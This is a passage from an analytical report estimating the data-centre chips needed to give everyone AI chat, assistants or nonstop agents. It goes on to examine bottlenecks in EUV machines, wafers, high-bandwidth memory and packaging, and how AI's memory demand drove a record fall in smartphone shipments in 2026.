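The rack spends nearly all of the 869 milliseconds reading the model's 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers. That reading time stays the same however many users share the rack. The rack can do arithmetic for some users while it reads memory for others, so the total time is the longer of the two. With one user, the rack writes 1,000 tokens in 870 milliseconds. With 869 users, it writes 869,000 tokens in 1,304 milliseconds, which is 869 times as many in one and a half times as long. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users no longer increases the number of tokens per second.

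Epoch AI then allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts tokens and the large model checks them. It also compared its calculations with 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. The calculations matched the runs best when Epoch AI assumed that racks achieve 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. This reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

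Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts. The last two columns below show its totals divided by 3.4 million chips and by 8 billion people.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all 3.4 million chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 216,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 65,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 5,400 |

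The fortyfold range in this table reflects the difference between a short chatbot exchange and a step in a long agent task, on the same chips with the same model, rather than a margin of error. Epoch AI chose the chatbot profile because it is close to the average request in a large sample of real traffic, and the agent profile because it matches typical requests from coding agents.

The totals leave out about 60 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If the missing chips were as good at inference as the ones counted, every total would be 2.5 times as large, but most of the older ones aren't. The totals are also based on every chip serving users at full speed all day. Multiplying by 2.5 for the missing chips, then dividing by five to allow for peaks, utilisation and training, leaves about half of each figure in the table.

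Even so, there was plenty of capacity for the AI people were using. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, probably most of them input. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, its output was about 130 million tokens a second, less than 1 per cent of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could generate with short prompts. One estimate put the total for all providers, input and output, at about 5 billion tokens a second, or four times Google's traffic.

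Epoch AI still expected a shortage because of how many tokens programmers could use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million written tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If the 47 per cent of the world's 30 million software engineers who already used AI daily used it this much, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With the longest prompts, all 3.4 million chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second.

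The upper end of that range is hard to believe, since it assumes that every engineer who uses AI daily spends the maximum allowed for some Apple employees. The lower end is based on actual use at Meta, and the chips could just about supply it. Epoch AI's stronger evidence for a coming shortage is that token traffic at Google and across the industry was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic went to small models, which need far less computing power per token.

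### An AI chip in every device

Phones are the easiest to count because everyone needs their own. If 8 billion people each replaced their phone every four years, they would buy 2 billion a year, nearly twice the number Counterpoint Research forecasts for 2026. If they also wanted AI chips in a laptop and a pair of glasses, the world would need 24 billion chips in use. Hardly any of these would add to demand for chips, though, because the NPU is part of a main processor that the device needs anyway.

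IDC's minimum for a generative AI phone is 30 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 1/66 of an H100's speed. Eight billion such phones would match the theoretical computing power of roughly 120 million H100s, more than twice the world's present stock of data-centre accelerators.

In practice most of that power would go unused. An iPhone 16 Pro can generate at most 27 tokens a second with a small model, so 5,000 tokens would take about three minutes. If its owner wanted only that many tokens a day, the NPU would be idle 99.8 per cent of the time, and nobody else could use it. The phone also couldn't run Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up more than sixty times the phone's memory.

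### Data-centre chips for everyone to share

How many shared chips people would need depends on what they do with AI. Three levels of use cover most of the possibilities.

A light user makes five requests a day, each with a 1,000-token answer, or 5,000 tokens in total. Someone with a daily assistant makes a hundred requests, or has the assistant make them while it books a trip or sorts out a bill. That uses 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what the average Meta employee used. The most demanding case is an agent that writes around the clock at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable to users. This adds up to about 3 million tokens a day. Because the agent never stops, its peak ratio is 1, and its allowances multiply the number of chips by 2.5 instead of five.

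| For 8 billion people | Light chat | Daily assistant | Always-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per person per day | 5,000 | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | 8,000 | 25,000 | 128,000 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 5,900 | 1,800 | 150 |
| Blackwell chips needed | 390,000 | 26 million | 4.6 billion |
| People per chip | 20,000 | 310 | 1.7 |
| H100-equivalents needed | 1 million | 64 million | 12 billion |
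| Compared with the stock at the end of 2026 | 2 per cent | 1.3 times | over 200 times |

Everyone on Earth could have light chats with a trillion-weight model every day using about 2 per cent of existing computing power. People could therefore come to depend on chatbots as much as they do on phones without noticeably affecting total chip demand.

A daily assistant for everyone is also close to feasible, though it would need slightly more computing power than the world has, and existing chips are already being used for other work. The 26 million chips also fall within the range of 10 to 50 million GPUs that Brockman gave in April 2026. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the average price that Epoch AI uses for an H100, the chips would cost $1.6 trillion, or $200 per person. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power, so the actual cost would be lower.

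### Agents that never stop

The estimate for always-running agents is much less certain than the other two. Epoch AI treated each request as a separate conversation, in which the chips process the whole prompt from scratch, but each of an agent's requests repeats nearly everything in the one before. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, but most of the agents' tokens were text repeated from earlier requests.

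An operator can avoid most of the repeated arithmetic by keeping the key-value cache, the stored results for earlier tokens, from one step to the next. Memory then becomes the limit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs a cache of a little over 4 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. At the memory speeds that real racks achieve, a rack could read the caches of about 850 agents fast enough to give each one 35 tokens a second. That is about 12 agents per chip, compared with 4 when the chips process everything from scratch, and speculative decoding would raise the number further. While agents wait for a website or a program, operators can move their caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, though SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, points out that doing this efficiently is difficult.

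Li and Bye started instead from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could build with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models, the range was 30 to 60 million, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

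If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips produced from 2025 to 2027 will have as much computing power as roughly 40 to 55 million GB300s. Claude Fable 5 would need about one GB300 for each running agent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro could run about 40 agents on one. Accounting for utilisation and training multiplies the number of chips needed by 2.5, so the total varies widely depending on the model.

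| Model | Agents per chip | Chips needed for 8 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 40 | 500 million |
| Kimi K2.6, keeping its cache between steps | about 12 | 1.7 billion |
| Kimi K2.6, processing everything from scratch | about 4 | 4.6 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 1 | 20 billion |

These figures come from different methods and are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. But they show that Brockman's original ratio of one GPU per person was not absurd. Someone who keeps one of the best models working day and night uses about the full capacity of one of the newest chips, so sharing saves little.

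It is doubtful that everyone would want an agent that writes nonstop. An agent that checks for new apartments every ten minutes, day and night, and writes 500 tokens each time would write 72,000 tokens a day. That is less than the daily assistant in the earlier table, and each check would use a chip for only a few seconds. To write 3 million tokens a day, an agent would have to be continuously producing something, such as software or research. Some people have that much work for an agent, and a company might run hundreds of them. But 8 billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours a week as 34 billion full-time workers, about four times the number of people alive. Li and Bye doubt whether demand will keep up with even the far smaller number of agents that chips made by 2027 could support.

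### A dedicated chip for each person

If each person had a chip that nobody else could use, the world would need 8 billion chips, regardless of how many tokens each person used. That is more than 2,000 times the number of H100s and closely related H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024, which was about 3.6 million according to Epoch AI.

At $25,000 each, 8 billion H100s would cost $200 trillion, well over a year and a half of the world's economic output. That is the average price large customers paid, which is lower than the H100's price at its release and excludes the rest of the server, the network and the building.

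An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With cooling and other equipment, a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100. One H100 for each of the world's eight billion people would therefore require 11 terawatts at full load, about three times the roughly 3.6 terawatts that the world's power stations produce on average. Newer chips do more work per watt, but each one draws more power, so replacing the H100s one for one would increase the total.

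Spread over five years, the chip would cost each person $417 a month. Electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $87. The total of about $500 a month is 25 times the price of an ordinary AI subscription and far more than most people in the world can afford.

The owner would also get worse service than someone who shared chips. Holding Kimi K2.6 would take seven H100s, so someone with a single H100 would be limited to models about the size of the 70-billion-weight one in the laptop comparison. The chip could generate up to 88 tokens a second with such a model. At that speed, it would finish the daily assistant's 100,000 tokens in 19 minutes and be idle for the rest of the day.

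### Which input matters most

The next table starts with the daily assistant, which needs 26 million Blackwell chips, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Blackwell chips needed | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per person per day | 10,000 to 1 million | 2.6 to 257 million | 100 |
| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | 8,000 to 128,000 | 8 to 309 million | 40 |
| Users | 1.2 to 8 billion | 4 to 26 million | 7 |
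| Serving share | 80 to 20 per cent | 16 to 64 million | 4 |
| Peak ratio | 1 to 3 | 13 to 39 million | 3 |
| Utilisation | 90 to 50 per cent | 23 to 41 million | 1.8 |

The number of tokens each person uses affects chip demand most. The range from 10,000 to a million is not extreme, since the average Meta employee already uses about a million. Prompt length has the next largest effect, and it tends to rise with token use because people who give an agent more to do also give it longer tasks. The choice of model is also among the largest factors. Li and Bye's chips could run 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5.

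The number of users affects chip demand much less than how much computing each person uses. Going from the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT every week to everyone alive would multiply the number of chips needed by about seven if each person used the same amount. If the 1.2 billion switched from light chat to a daily assistant, the number of chips would rise by a factor of 66. Smartphone makers could forecast demand fairly well from the number of people and how long they kept a phone, but a forecast for AI chips also has to account for how much computing each person uses.

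### Better chips and longer tasks

Newer chips and more efficient models reduce the number of chips needed for a given task. Nvidia reports that, for the same electricity, its GB300 can run up to 20 times as many coding agents as the older H200 when both use DeepSeek V4 Pro. That figure applies to one demanding standard of speed. Across all the world's chips, Li's index rose only about 1.8-fold in a year, partly because most owners keep their older chips in service.

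Improvements in software are probably larger. Stewart cites research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. None of the other technologies they examined, including DNA sequencing and lithium batteries, had become cheaper nearly as fast. If the number of chips needed fell as quickly as the cost, then a year from now, giving everyone a daily assistant of today's quality would take 2 million chips instead of 26 million. But part of the fall in cost may come from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so the number of chips needed probably falls more slowly.

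However, few people keep using last year's model for last year's tasks. Lengthening prompts from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplies the number of chips needed by twelve, which would cancel almost all of that gain. The heaviest users are increasing their use even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, so they are an early example of how people use agents when cost hardly limits them.

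Whether chips run short therefore depends on which of these trends is fastest. If token traffic keeps growing tenfold a year while the capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold, demand more than doubles relative to supply each year. Companies can close that gap by moving people to smaller models, as Epoch AI expects them to do for everyday use. For the hardest work, where customers insist on the best model, companies would need more chips.

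## Could the industry make that many chips, and what would run short?

Chipmakers could build the 26 million accelerators needed to give everyone a daily assistant, but that would take most of their capacity for a year or more. Eight billion accelerators are out of reach, since their processors alone would use about 76 years of the world's advanced wafer output. Memory is the scarcest part, and phones need it too. In 2026 AI companies bought so much memory that phone shipments fell by the most on record for a single quarter.

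### How an accelerator is made

Nvidia or another designer spends a year or more designing the circuits, then sends the files to a factory, usually one of TSMC's. The factory starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a photomask, and etches away the material the developed coating leaves bare. It repeats this layer by layer, in hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds dozens or hundreds of identical chips, called dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and other companies build the finished accelerators into servers.

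Epoch AI estimates that die production happens about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. Adding capacity takes far longer because other companies must first build the machines and buildings each stage needs.

### Lithography machines

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, then focuses it with nearly perfect mirrors. In early 2026 ASML could make about 70 machines a year, at $300 to $400 million each, according to Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

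Patel calculated how many of these machines it takes to make the chips for a gigawatt of servers. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, a gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so:

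passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could pay several times the current price for EUV machines without adding much to the total cost. The constraint is how many ASML can make. The work depends on specialists, such as the engineers at Carl Zeiss who make the mirrors, and nobody can train more of them quickly.

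EUV machines don't limit AI chip production yet. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of them, enough to make 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. By comparison, Patel expected the United States, which has most of the world's AI data centres, to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. He thinks the machines will become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. He expects about 700 of them by 2030, which could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

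That forecast may already be too low. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. If EUV output grew at the same rate, it would rise from 70 machines a year to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, whereas Patel expected 80 in 2027 and little more than 100 by the end of the decade. But *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of customer demand in both years, and that it is looking into a further expansion.

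### Leading-edge wafers

The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends mainly on their size. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer this gives:

phone processor of 105 mm²: 673.2 − 65.0 = 608 dies

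accelerator die of 814 mm²: 86.8 − 23.4 = 63 dies

The accelerator die is less than eight times as large as the phone processor, but a wafer holds almost ten times as many phone processors, because large dies leave more of the wafer's edge unused. Blackwell and other recent accelerators also use two of these dies each. The last column of the table compares the totals with the world's 2025 supply of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.2 to 3.5 million.

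| | Dies | Wafers, if no die has a defect | Years of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion phones | 1.2 billion | 2.0 million | 0.6 |
| 26 million accelerators (a daily assistant for everyone) | 52 million | 0.8 million | 0.25 |
| 100 million accelerators | 200 million | 3.2 million | 1 |
| 8 billion accelerators (one per person) | 16 billion | 254 million | 76 |

Light chat for everyone, with its 390,000 accelerators, would need only about 12,000 wafers, less than two days' supply.

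The real totals for accelerators are higher, because defects ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. Patel's figures allow a rough check. A rack of 72 accelerators draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator, so a gigawatt runs about 550,000 of them. If that gigawatt takes 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, each wafer yields about 10 accelerators, compared with 31 in the formula. Part of the difference comes from defects, and part from the other processors and network chips that the servers need. Rubin chips also draw more power than the ones in today's racks, so the number per wafer is probably below 10. At that rate, 100 million accelerators would take at least 10 million wafers, or three years of supply, and the daily assistant would take most of a year's supply.

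AI companies could get these wafers fairly easily in 2025 because they used only a small share of them. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 12 per cent of the 3- to 5-nanometre supply that year. They could outbid phone and PC companies if they wanted more.

Making that many chips has become much harder as AI chips have moved to the 3-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI customers would take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027, according to ksinq (2026), a blogger who follows the industry. The remaining 14 per cent is a share of 3-nanometre wafers only, not of all TSMC's leading-edge capacity, as ksinq assumes in concluding that phones, PCs and cars will have to share it. Makers of expensive phone processors are moving to the newer 2-nanometre process, and cheap phones use older ones. Still, the 3-nanometre and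 2-nanometre processes were both in short supply in September 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest shares, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

A new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Elon Musk has said he wants one that makes a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but could not quickly learn to make advanced chips. Even a factory that size would need more than 20 years to make the wafers for 8 billion accelerators.

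Chipmakers could also fall back on their older 7-nanometre factories. Patel considers this possible if AI companies become desperate, but notes that a large model runs on many chips at once. Data moves much more slowly between chips than within one, so replacing each new chip with several weaker ones loses more speed than their specifications suggest.

### Memory

Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the H200's 141, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That is 36 times as much memory as a phone with 8 gigabytes has. The B300's memory takes as much wafer area as the memory in 108 to 144 such phones, because a wafer holds only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. HBM dies give up space to the connections that run vertically through the stack, and one bad die can spoil the whole stack.

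The next table compares accelerators with 1.2 billion phones of 8 gigabytes each. The figures for processors again assume no defects.

| | Processor wafers, compared with the phones | Memory wafers, compared with the phones |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million accelerators | 0.4 times | 2.3 to 3.1 times |
| 100 million accelerators | 1.6 times | 9 to 12 times |
| 8 billion accelerators | 130 times | 720 to 960 times |

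AI chips therefore compete with phones much more for memory than for processors. If nobody made phones for a year, the memory saved would be enough for 8 to 11 million B300s, less than half of what the daily assistant would need.

Accelerators use HBM because they need speed more than capacity, even though a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides three or four times as many gigabytes. Patel explains that memory connects to a processor along its edges, where space is limited. One stack of the latest HBM has 2,048 connections, each carrying 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM in the same space along the edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, at most a twentieth as much, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

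Agents that work overnight might tolerate a slower chip, but Patel doubts there is a market for slower service. He estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of one of its models to a quarter or a fifth if customers accepted half the speed, and he thinks it hasn't done so because hardly anyone wants that trade. His argument is stronger for programmers, who wait for an agent's results, than for someone whose agent sorts out bills while they sleep.

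For now, AI companies are buying all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they can get. The four large American chip designers used nearly the entire supply in the second half of 2025, and all three major producers had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV lithography machines for them. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025.

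### Packaging

TSMC joins the processor and its HBM with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. A shortage of CoWoS capacity limited the supply of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC has expanded that capacity faster than any other stage of production.

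| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 |

The figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The 2026 estimate comes from the research firm TrendForce, and techsoda reports it in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The 2027 plan is market talk that Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and the 2028 plan comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

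If each of these wafers carries about 15 accelerators the size of a Blackwell, 130,000 wafers a month is enough for 23 million accelerators a year, and 260,000 is enough for 47 million. At the higher rate, TSMC could package the 26 million chips needed for the daily assistant in about seven months in 2028, but 8 billion chips would take 170 years.

Packaging capacity expands quickly because packaging is simpler than making wafers. The equipment arrives seven to nine months after TSMC orders it, or somewhat later, while a wafer factory takes years to build. TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20 per cent in early 2026 to 10 per cent by the end of the year. Even a 10 per cent gap leaves some customers without enough. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely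 tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

### Power and buildings

Finished accelerators need buildings and electricity. At 1.8 kilowatts each, 26 million of them would draw about 47 gigawatts, plus 20 to 30 per cent for cooling and losses. Eight billion would need several times the electricity the world now generates.

Patel thinks the United States can supply enough power for every AI chip the industry can make this decade. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, and together they can produce about 60 gigawatts of capacity a year, but developers are also installing ships' engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. These alternatives cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. If its price doubled, the cost of running an H100 would rise from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Data centres can also be built quickly, as Amazon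 showed by finishing one in eight months.

Patel is less confident about the supply of workers. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak, so building 100 gigawatts the same way would take about 400,000. Companies can reduce that number by assembling whole rows of servers in factories and shipping them to the site. But Patel was speaking early in the year. By October, continuing delays in data-centre construction were among the reasons investors feared a slowdown in AI spending (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

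These delays can leave finished chips idle, but they don't reduce the number of chips that factories make. An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many accelerators can be made. At the end of 2026 the scarcest part is HBM, followed closely by 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027.

### How AI took memory from phones

Memory makers lost money in 2023 because prices were very low, and they largely stopped building factories. Over the next two years, AI models began to reason at length and handle much longer texts, so their key-value caches grew and they needed far more memory. Patel says memory prices took about a year to rise in response, and the makers took another three to six months to start building again, by which time they had nowhere to put new machines.

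Memory makers could still change what their existing factories made. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, went furthest in switching from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and its profit margins rose, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. A second CSIS article, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, cites a projection that data centres would use about 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026.

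Phone makers had been paying about $3 to $4 for a gigabyte of DRAM, but by early 2026 the price had roughly tripled. In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen about 350 per cent from a year earlier, to four and a half times their previous level. Costs had been rising by 50 to 100 per cent a quarter, but in the third quarter they rose by a low double-digit percentage.

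Phone companies shipped 255.3 million smartphones that quarter, about 72 million (22 per cent) fewer than a year earlier. It was the steepest fall IDC has recorded. Counterpoint Research, which counts separately, found that shipments fell 20 per cent to their lowest level in 14 years (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*).

The memory makers' sales are further evidence that AI took memory from phones. DRAM revenue approached $200 billion in the third quarter, up 369 per cent in a year (Gangwar 2026, *Apple, Samsung, and other phone makers lower 2027 sales targets*). That is only slightly more than the 350 per cent rise in phone makers' memory costs. If prices rose by about as much for other buyers, the industry sold hardly any more memory than the year before, and the additional memory for data centres must have come largely out of other customers'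 supply. The comparison is rough, because HBM sells under different contracts and costs more per gigabyte.

Each phone that isn't made frees little memory for AI chips. If the 72 million missing phones would have had 6 gigabytes of memory each, that memory would have taken as much wafer area as the HBM in roughly 430,000 B300s. Broadcom alone recently shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a quarter. AI companies can therefore cause a large fall in phone production and still be short of memory.

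In late November, Counterpoint Research still expected smartphone shipments to fall by 13.9 per cent in 2026, and it forecast a further fall of 6 per cent in 2027, to just over a billion (IANS, *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026*, 2026). It had originally expected 2026 to be the low point, but memory makers are still diverting output from phones to AI and servers.

Phone makers seem more pessimistic. Gangwar lists seven brands' reported targets for 2027, which total 760 million phones, 13 per cent below the same brands' total for 2026. The targets may be cautious, and smaller brands could make up part of the difference, but a fall of only 6 per cent looks optimistic. Predictions can also be too gloomy. Early in 2026, Patel thought shipments might drop to 800 million that year, well below what the industry now expects, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

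### Why cheap phones suffer most

Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one. The table uses assumed DRAM prices of $3.50 a gigabyte before the shortage and $15.75 now, four and a half times as much. The phone prices and memory sizes are typical examples.

| Phone | DRAM | Memory cost before | Memory cost now | Increase as a share of the phone's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
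| $150 | 4 GB | $14 | $63 | 33% |
| $400 | 8 GB | $28 | $126 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 12 GB | $42 | $189 | 15% |

Flash storage, which holds photos and apps, has become more expensive too. Apple can absorb part of the increase because it earns a large profit on each phone, and its buyers can more easily afford the rest. A company that earns a few dollars on a $150 phone has to raise the price by nearly the full increase or stop selling the phone.

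Makers of cheap phones have also tended to buy memory without long-term contracts, according to Patel, while Apple usually fixes its memory prices for three months to a year. The lack of contracts could hurt these makers even more in the next two years, because they will have to compete for whatever memory isn't already committed to other buyers. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements, as Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani.

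The reported targets for 2027 fit this explanation. Gangwar reports cuts of 29 per cent for vivo and 25 per cent for Xiaomi, which sell many cheap phones, compared with 9.5 per cent for Samsung and 5.6 per cent for Apple. Honor is the exception among the seven, with a target equal to its 2026 sales. Its chief executive, Li Jian, said that some phones now have worse chips, cameras or memory to keep prices the same.

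Counterpoint Research expects the market for phones under $200 to keep shrinking. Some buyers will keep an old phone or buy a refurbished one instead, but people who have never owned a smartphone may have to go without. The typical entry-level phone in Sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024. If it had 2 gigabytes of DRAM, the rise in memory prices would add about $25 to the cost of making it. Cost already kept many people in poorer countries offline, and AI's demand for memory is slowing the spread of AI by making phones more expensive.

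### Why AI may move back to the cloud

The shortage also makes it more expensive to run AI on a phone. IDC expects less AI on devices and more in data centres until the shortage ends. A model with 4 billion weights takes up about 2.2 gigabytes, and that much DRAM now costs about $35, up from $8. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 38 gigabytes, which would cost about $600, up from $133.

Some phone makers are responding by putting less memory in their phones, according to IANS's account of a Counterpoint Research forecast. Phone makers are also dropping the versions with the least memory, which no longer make enough money, and this raises the minimum. Buyers in 2027 may therefore find fewer phones with either very little memory or a lot of it.

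Data centres use memory far more efficiently than phones, because many people share it. In the light-chat scenario, one accelerator serves about 20,000 people. If it has 288 gigabytes of HBM, each person's share is 14 megabytes, which takes as much wafer area as about 50 megabytes of ordinary DRAM. A small model on a phone needs more than forty times that amount of DRAM and gives worse answers. In the daily-assistant scenario, about 310 people share an accelerator, and each person's share is equivalent to a little over 3 gigabytes of DRAM. That is more than the small model on a phone uses, but the data-centre model has a trillion weights.

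Servers need ordinary DRAM as well, so these figures somewhat understate the memory a data centre uses. Even so, while memory is short, sharing it saves far more wafer area than HBM adds. The exception is an agent that runs continuously and occupies a large part of an accelerator. If the agent's work is simple enough for a small local model, a phone or laptop could do it with much less memory.

### What new factories could change by 2028

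Memory makers are now spending heavily. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani. In June it announced plans to spend 1,100 trillion won at three sites in South Korea over the coming decades and moved its Yongin schedule forward by 12 years. It warned that even this would not meet the demand it expected from AI, Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*.

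Little of this will help before 2028. Patel expects no important new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* reports that Micron will start moving equipment into its new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028. That factory probably won't produce much until 2029. TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026) reports a July estimate by Bank of America that SK Hynix might add only a sixth of its planned capacity by 2028.

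Memory makers expect a long shortage. Samsung said in July that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028, and SK Hynix said in October that it could last through 2030. Micron's customers are getting about half of the DRAM they ask for. But buyers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they need, and *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, a paper from the Canadian research institute CIGI, describes reports of hoarding by traders and large manufacturers. The real shortfall is therefore probably less than half of what customers need.

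Memory makers also benefit when customers believe the shortage will last, because those customers are more willing to sign multi-year contracts. However, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes how investors began in July to reconsider whether record spending on data centres would end in oversupply. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since their mid-year peak. Memory makers have built too much before, and prices could collapse again if AI companies cut their spending just as the new factories open.

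New factories will add too little memory capacity to end the shortage in 2027, so phone makers can get much cheaper memory that year only if AI companies buy less. From 2028 onwards, prices will depend more on how much the new factories produce. IDC expects no recovery in phone sales before 2028 and says manufacturers increasingly see higher costs as permanent.

New memory factories will also need EUV machines, which TSMC uses to make processors. If ASML's output becomes the main limit around 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects, every machine that goes to a memory factory will mean one fewer for TSMC. Memory makers hope to reduce their need for EUV by stacking DRAM's storage cells in many layers on a single chip, which would give far more gigabytes for each pass through a machine. They don't expect to produce stacked-cell DRAM until the end of the decade or the early 2030s, and they will have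 to replace much of their factory equipment to make it.

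## What would mass adoption do to the prices of chips and of AI?

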